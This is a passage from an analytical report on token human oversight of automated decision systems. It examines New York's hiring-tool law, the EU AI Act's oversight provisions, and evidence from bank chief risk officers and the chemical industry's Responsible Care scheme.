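By the standard of the planted-error test, the department's own review was close to nominal. Such weak review also made the loophole less valuable, because an employer that expects no inspection can ignore the law without inventing a human role. If an employer thought it had a 1 per cent chance of paying the maximum fine, its expected cost would be about $5,500 a year. Token checks should matter more to employers when enforcement is strict enough to worry them but doesn't reveal what reviewers do.

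New York may now be entering that phase. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has a new commissioner, a larger budget and more staff, and advises companies to list the automated employment tools they use. A demonstration could show how much weight a score carries, but the department would need access to the employer's records to find out how long a recruiter spends on each application.

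### The EU's AI Act

For high-risk systems, the AI Act makes human oversight compulsory, and providing it does not excuse an organisation from its other duties. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital that added a doctor to sign off on the system's output would still have every other duty, unlike an employer in New York, which might avoid an audit by adding a recruiter.

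Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act exempts some systems in sensitive fields from the high-risk category if they pose no significant risk, for example because they do not materially influence decisions. The exemption covers systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, look for deviations from earlier human decisions, or prepare for a human assessment. A tool that sorts applications by date would probably qualify.

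This gives providers a reason to describe a tool as mere preparation for a human decision. The drafters limited that temptation by, among other things, requiring providers to document their reasoning before they sell the system and always counting systems that profile people as high-risk. Software that scores job applicants on their personal characteristics would stay high-risk even if a recruiter made every final choice. The New York loophole should be much narrower in Europe, at least for hiring.

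The Act's duties are more settled than the dates on which they take effect. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, which would probably include the hospital's scan-reading tool. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. An organisation would therefore need to check the current text to know whether Article 14 already binds it.

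Article 14 is also weaker than it first appears. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine its requirement that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which they believe is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. But awareness is a modest goal. The duty to enable it also falls on the provider, while the bias arises at the deployer, where workload and office culture shape how people use the system. A provider that put a warning in the manual could reasonably claim to have complied, even if the deployer gave reviewers five seconds per case. A breach would also be hard to prove, because often nobody knows which candidate a recruiter should have chosen, and a regulator would need to know this to show that she deferred too much to the system.

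### Do oversight rules legitimise flawed tools?

Green argues that oversight rules legitimise flawed algorithms because human reviewers are weak, and most of the experiments confirm that weakness. The conclusion also depends on what the law would allow if organisations could not point to a human reviewer.

| Rule | Use without a human check | Use with a check that the authorities accept |
|---|---|---|
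| GDPR, Article 22 | Only under a contract, a law or consent, with safeguards | Article 22 does not apply |
| UK Act of 2025 | More widely allowed, with safeguards | Those safeguards do not apply |
| Local Law 144 | Allowed, with a yearly audit and notices | No audit if the tool does not outweigh other criteria |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Not allowed | Allowed, with all the other duties |

Green's argument is most convincing where the law forbids unchecked use, as the AI Act does for high-risk systems, because any harm the tool does then comes from a use that the check made legal. But those who adopt such rules could answer that legislators might otherwise have left the tools unregulated, and that even a poor reviewer is slightly better than none.

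The argument applies differently in New York because Local Law 144 does not ban any tool, however biased, and the department's guidance confirms that employers need not take any specific action on an audit's results. The human role therefore does not make a forbidden tool usable, but it can remove an audit that might have embarrassed the employer into replacing the tool. White's clients fit this pattern, which is closer to substituting one safeguard for another than to legitimation.

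Stricter duties may also reduce the use of AI. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City, in order to comply with the law. If employers had been unable to avoid the law's duties by involving a human, more of them might have done the same, or they might have paid for audits instead. One company's reply is too little evidence to tell which.

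Green also claims that oversight rules shift blame from institutions to front-line staff, an effect Elish calls the moral crumple zone. Articles 14 and 26 place duties on companies and agencies rather than on the individual reviewer, and the *SCHUFA* ruling extended responsibility to a company that had argued that someone else made the decision. But an employer with a legal duty can still discipline the recruiter.

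### Making oversight demonstrable

Critics of token checks disagree about whether to repair oversight or stop relying on it. Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review and approve the case. Laux and Ruschemeier would keep Article 14 but have the technical standards under it refer to the latest research on automation bias, and would hold both providers and deployers to those standards. A hospital could then no longer defend a five-second review by pointing to the doctor's training certificate if research had shown that such reviews fail.

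An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, recommends that the Act require randomised controlled trials of human oversight for high-risk systems. It recommends against deploying a system in its tested form if the trial finds biases that the overseers cannot prevent. The Joint Research Centre's experiment was close to such a trial, and its generic AI would have failed under this rule.

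Trials would make it much harder to pass off a hollow check as a real one, but they have limits. If a tool errs once in a hundred cases, a trial with 1,000 ordinary cases contains about ten errors, too few to tell a mediocre reviewer from a good one. The organisers would have to plant errors, which requires knowing the right answers. That is feasible for brain scans and much harder for hiring, although a trial can still measure bias by giving equally qualified applicants different names. Reviewers may also try harder during a trial than on an ordinary night shift, and a check that passes can get worse within a year, so a regulator would need to repeat the trial without warning. It would also have to keep scrutinising organisations that pass, whereas some regulators inspect members of industry safety schemes less often.

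An easier approach is to inspect the system's design. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) argue that Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 14 of the AI Act both take too simple a view of human involvement. They classify systems by what a person's answer can change. If a route planner offers a driver one route to accept or reject, she is only "trivially monitoring" it. If it offers several, her choice determines the result. If she and the planner work out the route together, her answers shape the calculation throughout. Regulators could use this classification to reject systems that let the human change nothing of substance. They would still miss the signing doctor if her software lets her rewrite any result, because her check is nominal because of how she acts, not because of what the software permits. Chiodo and colleagues also warn that a designer can add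 pointless questions to make a system look more interactive.

New York State legislators have proposed different approaches to human review. Fisher Phillips describes two bills from 2024 that would have required audits even where people made the final decision, which would have removed the legal incentive for a token check. A bill from January 2026, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), would instead prohibit automated employment decisions without "meaningful human review". This would strengthen the incentive, because an employer could not use the tool without a reviewer. Whether a token check was enough would depend on how officials tested the word "meaningful".

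These laws show what an organisation can gain from a human check and how likely a nominal one is to satisfy the authorities, but not how many organisations respond to that incentive or whether those that do hand more decisions to the machine. To study this under Local Law 144, a researcher would need employers' records from before and after the final rules of April 2023, showing how many applicants each tool rejected, how long recruiters spent on the rest, and which employers cancelled audits. If employers that cancelled audits because a human was involved also let the tool reject more applicants without anyone reading their applications, the human role would have led to those applicants losing both the audit and human review.

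## Bank risk before and after chief risk officers were appointed

American banks provide the closest record of what organisations do after they appoint an overseer partly to satisfy the law. Many created the post of chief risk officer from around 2000. Banks regularly report their holdings to regulators, so researchers could compare how much risk they took with and without such an officer.

### Why banks created the post

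A chief risk officer is the executive who oversees how much risk a bank takes as a whole. According to the University of Toronto, the post became popular after the US government responded to a series of scandals with new rules in the early 2000s. One of these rules, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, followed the scandal at the energy company Enron. Newswise reports that the act required banks and other large companies to manage risk better and address fraud. Chief executives promoted their risk experts to show that they were complying.

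American Banker's *Spotlight on Risk Role's Clout, Influence* reported that 19 of the 25 largest banking companies had chief risk officers, up from seven five years earlier. Some banks without one had people doing similar work in less senior positions. The appointment was therefore often a promotion for someone who already managed risk, and a bank without a chief risk officer could still have a check on its risk-taking, unlike the hospital that openly has none.

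### Which derivatives rose

Pernell, Jung and Dobbin studied the derivatives held by the 157 largest US banks between 1995 and 2010. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a currency or a borrower's ability to repay. Banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use over-the-counter options, swaps and credit derivatives, the riskiest kinds. They were no more likely to use futures and forwards, which are older and generally safer.

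In an over-the-counter contract, two parties deal with each other directly rather than through an exchange. According to the OCC, the federal agency that supervises national banks, the parties can tailor the contract to their needs but face more risk that the other side will not pay. Such contracts also tend to be harder to sell.

The university's press release illustrates the finding with JP Morgan, which promoted a chief risk officer in 2002. It puts the bank's credit derivatives at $366 million that year, more than $1 billion the next and more than $8 billion in 2008. The 2002 figure should be $366 billion, because the OCC lists 366,050 for the end of that year in a table measured in millions of dollars. If the later figures are also too small by a factor of a thousand, they should be more than $1 trillion and more than $8 trillion.

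The corrected figures are still notional amounts, the sums on which the parties calculate their payments, and do not measure risk. Suppose a bank agrees to pay 5 per cent a year on $100 million and to receive a variable rate in return. If the variable rate is 4 per cent, the bank loses $1 million that year, and the $100 million never changes hands. Some derivatives also reduce risk. Of the $635 billion in credit derivatives that US commercial banks held at the end of 2002, $343 billion was protection they had bought against defaults by others, and $291 billion was protection they had sold.

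JP Morgan is also weak evidence of cause and effect. At the end of the year it promoted its officer, it already held 58 per cent of all the credit derivatives at US commercial banks. The whole market was also growing. Banks' credit derivatives had risen more than elevenfold in five years, and their swaps had grown about five and a half times since 1995, while their futures and forwards had grown by only about half. A bank that followed the market would have shown much the same pattern without appointing anyone.

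Comparing banks with and without an officer gives better evidence, because both groups traded in the same market. The selection effect could still distort this comparison, since a bank that planned to expand into complex derivatives had more reason than others to appoint a risk officer.

### Careless traders or ambitious risk officers

If the officers did cause the increase, they may have made traders less careful (organisational licensing), or they may themselves have favoured the derivatives. Pernell told the university that risk managers had lost influence during the 1990s boom, when few people feared a catastrophe. They won it back by promising to maximise "risk-adjusted returns", meaning profit relative to the risk taken.

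Seeking the most profit per unit of risk can raise a bank's total risk. For example, one portfolio might be expected to earn $10 million a year, give or take $10 million, and another $30 million, give or take $20 million. An officer who wants to minimise risk would choose the first, but one who wants the most profit per unit of risk would choose the second, even though its results may vary twice as much. Pernell says the officers saw derivatives as a way to bring risk up to the limit the rules allowed. The officers wanted a commercial role, and *Risk Management at Crunch Time* says corporate governance guidelines of the time also encouraged risk managers to act as "business partners".

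These chief risk officers had real influence, so they were not nominal overseers. If they were the main cause of the rise in derivatives, we can learn little from the banks about a doctor who signs without changing anything.

Licensing, in which the managers of trading desks police themselves less once a risk officer is appointed, would be more relevant here, but the researchers inferred it. Their records of derivatives holdings show what a bank held, not how its managers behaved. Pernell suggests only that the new post "may have" reduced managers' incentive to police themselves. To observe licensing, a researcher would need to know how often desk managers rejected their own traders' proposals before and after the appointment.

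The officers' agenda explains the pattern of derivatives at least as well as licensing does. Officers who favoured particular instruments would increase the use of those and leave the use of futures unchanged. Managers who had become careless might be expected to take less care with every kind of contract, although carelessness with simple contracts may barely show in the figures.

Canada is another reason to doubt that appointing a chief risk officer was enough by itself to make banks take more risk. Many Canadian banks appointed one before the financial crisis of 2008 but had far less trouble with derivatives than American banks. Pernell wonders whether the Canadian officers had a different agenda, or whether chief executives and large investors kept them under better control. After the crisis, chief risk officers became still more common in American banks, but largely turned away from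 risky derivatives. If an appointment reliably made traders careless, the spread of the post should have worked against this retreat, though fear of another crisis and tighter regulation could have outweighed that effect.

A vacancy in the chief risk officer's post would offer a cleaner test. If desk managers relax because someone else is in charge of risk, they should become more careful when that person leaves and nobody takes over. Researchers could look for this at banks that left the post empty. At JP Morgan, by contrast, the chief executive took on the job when the chief risk officer retired, until the bank could name a successor.

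### Banks that the law forced to act

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 makes it easier to separate the effect of having a chief risk officer from a bank's reasons for appointing one. The Act required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on their board. The committee needed an independent chair, a meeting every quarter and at least one member with experience in managing risk. Regulators implementing the Act also required banks with at least $50 billion in assets to have a chief risk officer, who had to report to both the committee and the chief executive. Banks had until 2015 to comply.

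Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) followed 94 banks from 2005 to 2015 in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*. They measured risk mainly by volatility, which is how much a bank's share price swings from day to day. They compared the banks in two ways.

#### Difference-in-differences

A difference-in-differences study compares how much two groups change over the same period. Suppose that volatility falls from 3.0 to 2.0 per cent at banks that had to create a committee, and from 3.2 to 2.0 per cent at banks that already had one. The first group became safer by 1.0 point and the second by 1.2 points. The method therefore attributes an increase of 0.2 points to the new committees, even though risk fell at both groups. In the equation

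risk = β₀ + β₁ × treated + β₂ × after + β₃ × (treated × after) + other factors

The variable "treated" is 1 for a bank that had to create a committee, and "after" is 1 for the years after the change. The coefficient of interest is β₃, which is 0.2 in this example.

The method assumes that risk in the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. If so, it doesn't matter that one group was riskier to begin with, or that Dodd-Frank changed many other rules at the same time, as long as those rules affected both groups equally.

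Of the 52 banks that were large enough for the committee rule to apply both in 2010 and when it took effect, 38 already had a committee when the Act passed and 14 did not yet comply. Only four banks had to appoint a chief risk officer, while 19 already had one. Balasubramanyan and colleagues left out the years in which a bank was still preparing to comply.

| Measure of risk | Banks that had to add a committee | Banks that had to add an officer |
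|---|---|---|
| Daily volatility | No significant effect | Significantly higher |
| Losses on the worst days for the share price | No significant effect | Significantly higher |
| Estimated chance of default | Significant in some versions | Higher, not significant |
| Derivatives trading | No significant effect | Higher, not significant |
| Daily volatility, leaving out 2008 and 2009 | No significant effect | No significant effect |

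Appointing an officer was associated with a large increase in volatility, equal to 23 per cent of the typical bank's volatility, but this result depended on four banks and on the crisis years. Volatility had risen more during the crisis at banks that already had an officer or a committee, so it had further to fall afterwards. As in the example above, that fall could make the four new officers look harmful even if they had no effect. Four reluctant banks did not significantly increase their derivatives trading after they appointed officers, which is also relevant to the earlier study.

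#### Regression discontinuity

The second method uses the size threshold. A bank with $11 billion in assets is much like one with $9 billion, but only the larger bank must have a committee. If risk changes smoothly with size except for a jump at $10 billion, the rule is a likely cause of the jump.

Balasubramanyan and colleagues studied banks with between $3 billion and $17 billion in assets. They included only banks above the threshold that had not complied when the Act passed and banks below it that still had no committee. Risk was slightly lower above the threshold, but the difference was not statistically significant.

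This is close to the most important comparison for nominal oversight, because it compares banks that had a committee only because they were required to with similar banks that had none. But nobody measured whether the committees were nominal, and the banks without one still had boards, auditors and federal supervisors. Other Dodd-Frank rules, including one on stress tests, also applied from $10 billion in assets, so a helpful effect of stress tests could have offset a harmful effect of committees.

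The researchers could not use this method for chief risk officers because they found only two suitable banks just below $50 billion and one just above. They nonetheless write in their introduction that the method gave no evidence of an effect for officers, which could mislead a reader into thinking they had tested for one. All their evidence on officers comes from the difference-in-differences comparison.

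#### The published version

When Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues published the study in a journal as *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (2024), they again found no evidence that committees or officers affect risk. In *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023), they explain that they extended the data to 2018 and ran 120 versions of the analysis. Risk was significantly lower in 3 per cent of these, significantly higher in 14 per cent and not significantly different in the rest. They still had too few banks near $50 billion to use the size threshold for officers.

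The results lean towards higher risk. If each of the 120 versions had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, split evenly between increases and decreases, chance alone would produce about three significant increases. The researchers found about 17. However, the versions reuse the same banks and similar measures, so one unusual bank could produce many of the 17.

Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggest two explanations for the lack of a clear effect. Some banks may have examined their risks more closely and cut back, while others grew more confident and took on more, which would leave the average unchanged. Banks may also have created the posts without giving them any power, though the researchers wonder whether supervisors would have let them. Banks used the word "risk" an average of 170 times in their annual filings to shareholders in 2005 and 322 times in 2015, but the increase was not significantly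 larger at the banks that the law had forced to act.

The study makes it less likely that a mandatory post causes a large increase in risk. But with 14 banks in one group and four in the other, researchers could easily miss a small increase, which would be enough for a very weak check to do net harm.

### Having an officer and giving her power

The studies so far record whether a bank had a chief risk officer or a risk committee. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2010) measures how strong a bank's risk management was, using an index for the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies (companies that own one or more banks). A company scored higher if its chief risk officer was among its five best-paid executives and earned a salary closer to the chief executive's. It also scored higher if the directors on its risk committee had worked in banking and if the committee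 met often.

Companies that scored high in 2006 did better in the crisis that followed. They held fewer mortgage-backed securities without a guarantee from a government-sponsored agency, traded fewer derivatives and had a smaller share of bad loans. Between 2000 and 2008, a company's risk also tended to be lower in the year after its score rose. When the score rose by one standard deviation, overall volatility was 0.6 standard deviations lower, and the company's losses on the stock market's worst days were 0.62 standard deviations lower.

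Balasubramanyan and colleagues point out that the index counts a chief credit officer or chief compliance officer with company-wide duties as a chief risk officer. By this definition, every company had one by 2008. Throughout the period, every company also had a committee that dealt with risk. By the end of the period, therefore, the companies differed only in how much standing, expertise and attention they gave to the job. This makes the index a better measure of substantive oversight than a count of job titles. However, high pay only suggests that an officer has power, and Ellul and Yerramilli did not record how often an officer stopped a trade.

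Their finding on derivatives fits poorly with the idea that powerful officers drove the boom. If risk-seeking officers were responsible, the best-paid ones should have worked at the companies that traded the most derivatives, but companies that scored high on the index traded less. Both studies could be right if weak officers reassured their colleagues while strong ones restrained them, as organisational licensing would predict. But the index also covers the board committee, so experienced directors could have held back an ambitious officer. The two studies also used different samples and definitions of a chief risk officer.

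A cautious culture, rather than the risk officer, could explain the lower risk, since a careful bank may both pay its risk officer well and avoid dangerous trades. Ellul and Yerramilli compared each company with itself over time, which removes any constant difference in culture. They also used older data on each company's risk and other characteristics to allow for the possibility that past risk had shaped its controls. The result held under these methods. But if a company hired a more cautious chief executive, who promoted the risk officer and sold the risky assets in the same year, the officer might still appear to have caused the drop in risk.

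Other studies found that an overseer's position in the organisation matters. Ellul and Yerramilli cite work by Keys and colleagues, who found fewer loan defaults at mortgage lenders where the risk manager earned a larger share of top executives' pay. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite research by Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, who found that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board gave shareholders better returns in 2007 and 2008, while having a risk committee made no difference. They also describe a study by Hines and Peters, who found that risk committees set up voluntarily by financial institutions between 1994 and 2008 had a largely symbolic effect.

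### From trading desks to AI systems

A chief risk officer sets limits for a whole bank and may never see most of its trades, whereas the signing doctor approves each result individually. The officer's closest counterpart at the hospital would be an executive in charge of AI risk. Licensing could arise in either role, because colleagues can leave the problem to the officer or the doctor.

The difference between a title and the power to act should matter for AI too. A regulator who wants to know whether a hospital's AI risk executive has real power should ask whom she reports to, whether she controls a budget and when she last delayed or withdrew a tool. Her incentives matter just as much. If her bonus depends on how many departments adopt AI, she has much the same incentive as a bank officer who wants to maximise risk-adjusted returns, and giving her more power could increase the hospital's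 risk.

The reassuring part of the bank evidence is harder to apply to AI because large American banks have other safeguards if a risk committee is hollow. They must hold capital against losses, and federal supervisors examine them regularly. These outside controls appear to matter, since Yilmaz (2023) found that after a 2018 law loosened oversight of some large bank holding companies, their risk and profits rose. An employer that uses a hiring tool in New York has faced nothing like this supervision. Even if a mandatory committee did little damage at banks, a token check could easily do more where nobody else is looking.

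Share prices would also be a poor measure of risk-taking with AI, because they respond to losses that shareholders expect to bear, while much of the harm from a missed bleed or an unfair rejection falls on patients and job applicants. A hospital company that shifted the blame to its doctor could therefore injure more people without its shares becoming more volatile. Researchers would need more direct figures, like the derivatives holdings that banks had to report every quarter. They could apply both of the methods that Balasubramanyan and colleagues used if a law required human oversight only in organisations above a certain size, and made organisations on both sides of the threshold report their use of AI and their spending on testing it.

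## Members and non-members of safety schemes: nominal oversight compared with none

Few of the bank studies could distinguish token posts from powerful ones. The American chemical industry allows a closer comparison. From 1989, some of its companies belonged to Responsible Care, a safety scheme with little enforcement, while others made similar products outside it. Both groups had to report their toxic emissions and serious accidents to the government, so researchers could compare their performance.

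The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety rules, had authority over members and non-members alike. As with the banks, the studies therefore compare government regulation plus a weak scheme with government regulation alone. Responsible Care covered whole companies rather than a machine's outputs, but it gave members a reassuring label that did not depend on results, much as the doctor's signature does for her hospital.

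### How Responsible Care worked

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the American public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so each suffered for the others' accidents. The industry's main trade association responded with a safety scheme called Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt. Those members made most of the industry's output.

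King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe six codes containing more than 100 management practices in areas such as pollution, process safety and emergency response. The codes required these practices without specifying the results companies had to achieve. One required an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but not by how much. Each company set its own target, and King and Lenox note that a programme to use less office paper could have met the requirement.

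Companies also assessed their own progress. Each year the chief executive signed the assessment and sent it to the association, and no outsider had to verify it. The association's policy was to revoke the membership of any company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had expelled none for this when King and Lenox published their study in 2000. One of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law often limits how far companies may punish one another.

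Outsiders who tried to check on members learned little. In 1992 a public interest group telephoned 192 members' plants and asked nine questions about policies the scheme required them to make public. According to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014), 58 per cent responded, and only 17 per cent of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996, but when the group repeated its test two years later, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the information.

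### The "smoke screen" argument

Economists would expect such a scheme to attract companies that want the label without doing the work. King and Lenox explain how it could also make those companies worse. When companies respond to public pressure in different ways, outsiders can tell which ones are serious and press the others to improve. Once all the companies adopt the same code, they look alike, an effect King and Lenox call a "smoke screen".

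Membership also protects a company after an accident, because the company can cite the code as evidence that it was not negligent. A poor performer that joins therefore faces less pressure, and may do less about its pollution than it would have outside the scheme. This resembles blame transfer, except that a code protects the company rather than a person. The protection works only while outsiders find it hard to measure how members perform.

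Other scholars expected the scheme to succeed without penalties. They thought executives of lagging companies would feel ashamed in front of their peers, and members would teach one another better methods. The association held thousands of meetings a year at which this could happen.

There is some evidence that the scheme protected the industry's reputation. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King studied how much an accident at one chemical company harms other chemical companies. This harm increased after a major industry crisis and decreased after the industry formed Responsible Care. Members may have become safer, or outsiders may have been too easily reassured.

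### Slower progress on pollution

King and Lenox compared members with non-members using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They added up each plant's reported releases of 246 toxic chemicals, weighted by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's total with the total expected for its size and branch of the industry.

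Companies were more likely to join if they polluted more than others in their sector or belonged to a dirtier sector. Large and well-known companies also joined more often, probably because they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Because of this selection effect, members' higher pollution is not evidence against the scheme.

Once the scheme had begun, members improved their emissions relative to their branch of industry more slowly than non-members did. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, but that test relies only on companies that joined or left between 1990 and 1996.

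They also compared the years after the scheme began with the three years before. The table shows how much the yearly rate of emission cuts increased, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Non-members | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 10.8 | 1.7 |
| Companies, allowing for lasting differences between them | 11.9 | 1.1 |
| Plants | 13.1 | 5.7 |
| Plants, allowing for lasting differences between them | 19.3 | 10.7 |

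The gap between members and non-members is statistically significant in every row. In the company figures, members kept almost the same pace as before, while non-members sped up. The plant figures are more favourable to members, who also sped up, but by less than non-members.

These figures do not prove that members relaxed. King and Lenox suggest that the scheme may have directed outsiders' attention to the companies that had not joined. If so, non-members improved because they had no label to protect them from scrutiny, which would be an argument for leaving an organisation openly without oversight. Members may also have had fewer easy cuts left to make.

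### Separating the scheme from the companies that joined it

A company that finds it hard to cut pollution has an extra reason to join a scheme. Members would then make slower progress than non-members even if the scheme had no effect. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to remove this bias with instrumental variables, which are factors that make a company more or less likely to join but don't otherwise affect the outcome.

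They give the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow has less to lose by promising to cut pollution, so it is more likely to join the scheme. If it joins, all its plants become members, so a Dow plant in Louisiana becomes a member for reasons unconnected with Louisiana. If plants like this one then pollute more than similar plants whose sister plants face no pressure, the scheme is the likely cause.

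In its simplest form the calculation divides one difference by another:

effect of membership = difference in pollution ÷ difference in the share of plants that are members

Suppose 60 per cent of plants with a sister plant under pressure are members, compared with 40 per cent of other plants. Also suppose that plants with such a sister pollute 2 per cent more on average. The pressure has changed membership at one plant in five, so those plants must account for the whole increase. Membership is therefore estimated to raise a plant's pollution by 2 ÷ 0.2 = 10 per cent.

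The method fails if the pressure in New Jersey affects Louisiana in some other way. Dow might use what it learned in New Jersey to clean up both plants, which would make the scheme look better than it is. Or it might move its dirtiest production to Louisiana, which would make the scheme look worse. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger assume that a cleaner process at one plant does not make it much cheaper to clean up another. They also checked whether their instruments gave compatible answers and found no sign of a conflict, though no test can prove that an instrument is valid. Another of their instruments, whether a company had belonged to the trade association before the scheme existed, is more doubtful than the Dow example, because companies that joined a lobbying group early may also treat pollution differently.

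Their working version covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Membership was associated with roughly 20 per cent more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee before the analysis used instrumental variables. With them, the difference shrank to between 3 and 5 per cent and was not statistically significant. Most of the apparent harm therefore reflected which companies had joined. In some versions of the analysis, however, membership raised pollution per employee by 7 to 9 per cent.

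Their 2013 article covered 3,278 plants and reported a much larger effect. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the scheme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equal to nearly four years of that decline.

The estimate grew so much between versions that it must depend heavily on the choice of data and instruments, so the figure of 15.9 per cent is less certain than it looks. The evidence that the scheme failed to reduce pollution is stronger, because even in the working version the largest reduction within the margin of error was only 2 per cent.

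In the working version, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also found that membership did more harm at plants that had been relatively clean. They think these plants were more likely to use the scheme as a substitute for effort, while pressure or advice from other members may have helped the dirtiest plants a little. But they found a statistically significant reduction at only about 1 per cent of members' plants.

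### Fewer accidents

The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached the opposite conclusion on safety. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they studied 304 serious accidents at 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. Each accident killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

Members had 1.59 of these accidents a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12 for non-members. But companies with more dangerous plants may have been more likely to join, so Finger and Gamper-Rabindran again used an instrument. This was the share of a company's toxic emissions made up of hazardous air pollutants, which federal law already required it to control. A company with a high share had to clean up anyway, so it gave up little by joining a scheme that called for pollution cuts. The equipment for controlling these pollutants burns or absorbs gases before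 they leave the plant. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that it does not prevent falls or explosions, so the instrument should affect accidents only through membership of the scheme.

The table gives their estimates of yearly accidents per 100 members' plants, with the scheme and without it.

| Kind of accident | Without the scheme | With the scheme | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 | −2.99 |
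| Process accidents, and accidents involving breaches of rules that the codes also covered | 6.70 | 0.95 | −5.75 |
| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 | −0.60 (not significant) |

By these estimates, the scheme prevented 69.3 per cent of serious accidents at members' plants, or about 240 over the whole period. Members and non-members together had 304 in that time. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran value the avoided losses at $180 million to $800 million a year. This is the strongest evidence from the chemical industry against the view that a weakly enforced scheme makes companies careless.

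The size of the benefit is doubtful, however. The estimates imply that members would have had nearly four times as many accidents as non-members if they had stayed outside the scheme. The estimated rate without the scheme is also higher for the accidents in the second row (6.70) than for all serious accidents (4.31), which is impossible because the total includes them. The first two reductions are statistically significant at the 10 per cent level but not at the usual 5 per cent level.

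The published article also gives a more cautious estimate, from matching members' plants with non-members' plants that had similar measured characteristics. By this method, the scheme prevented 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants. Members had 1.59, so this would be a reduction of about 29 per cent from the 2.25 expected without the scheme. Matching cannot allow for unmeasured differences, but it does not rely on the instrument, and it also suggests that members became safer.

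The benefit may not have lasted. When Li and colleagues applied a similar method to the years 1995 to 2010, they found no significant effect of membership on accidents. They suggest that the scheme helped only in its early years, or that other companies later caught up.

### How one scheme could raise pollution and prevent accidents

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the contrast by the costs and benefits to a company of each kind of improvement. An explosion damages the company's own property, raises its insurance costs and exposes it to claims. Managers can prevent many accidents by paying attention to safety and reorganising work, and employees have an obvious interest in helping them. Cutting pollution, however, often requires expensive new equipment, and a company may gain nothing by reducing emissions that the law does not limit.

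If safety is already profitable, even a weak scheme can help by reminding managers of that. The chief executive had to sign a yearly report and face other chief executives at regional meetings, and plants had to audit their own safety. An audit can find a faulty valve even if nobody outside the company reads the result. The scheme may therefore have been a partly working check on safety rather than a nominal one. On pollution, however, a company could satisfy the code by doing very little, and it had a financial reason to do so.

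This fits the model in which a hospital pays for only 40 per cent of the harm it causes. Chemical companies bore much of the losses from their accidents, but their pollution mostly harmed their neighbours. A token check on AI should likewise be most dangerous where the errors harm other people, such as rejected job applicants.

None of these studies tested whether the scheme led companies to shift effort from pollution control to safety. If it did, the two results would be connected.

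### What outside certification added

In 2002 the trade association decided that outsiders should certify its members. Certification became compulsory from 2005, and every member had to obtain it by the end of 2007 and renew it every three years. If the scheme had failed because nobody checked on its members, performance should have improved from then on.

In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) applied the difference-in-differences method to 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found that certification had no statistically significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents, even after they allowed for companies having chosen to join.

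In their 2014 version, Li and colleagues suggest that certification added little because plants already had good reasons to prevent accidents. Its figures point to another explanation, that serious accidents were too rare for a moderate improvement to show. Members' plants had only about 55 in sixteen years, or three to four a year, and none in 2004, the year before certification became compulsory.

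Certification may have helped more with pollution, where the scheme had been failing. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. Li and colleagues cite an earlier paper by the same three researchers as some evidence that members cut pollution more than non-members after certification began. If that is right, companies that had used a self-assessed scheme as cover improved once a third party assessed them.

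The equivalent for AI would be an outside test of the reviewer, for example with planted errors. The chemical evidence suggests that such a test would help most where the organisation has little reason of its own to catch errors, and that researchers should not rely on rare disasters to measure the improvement.

### Fewer planned inspections

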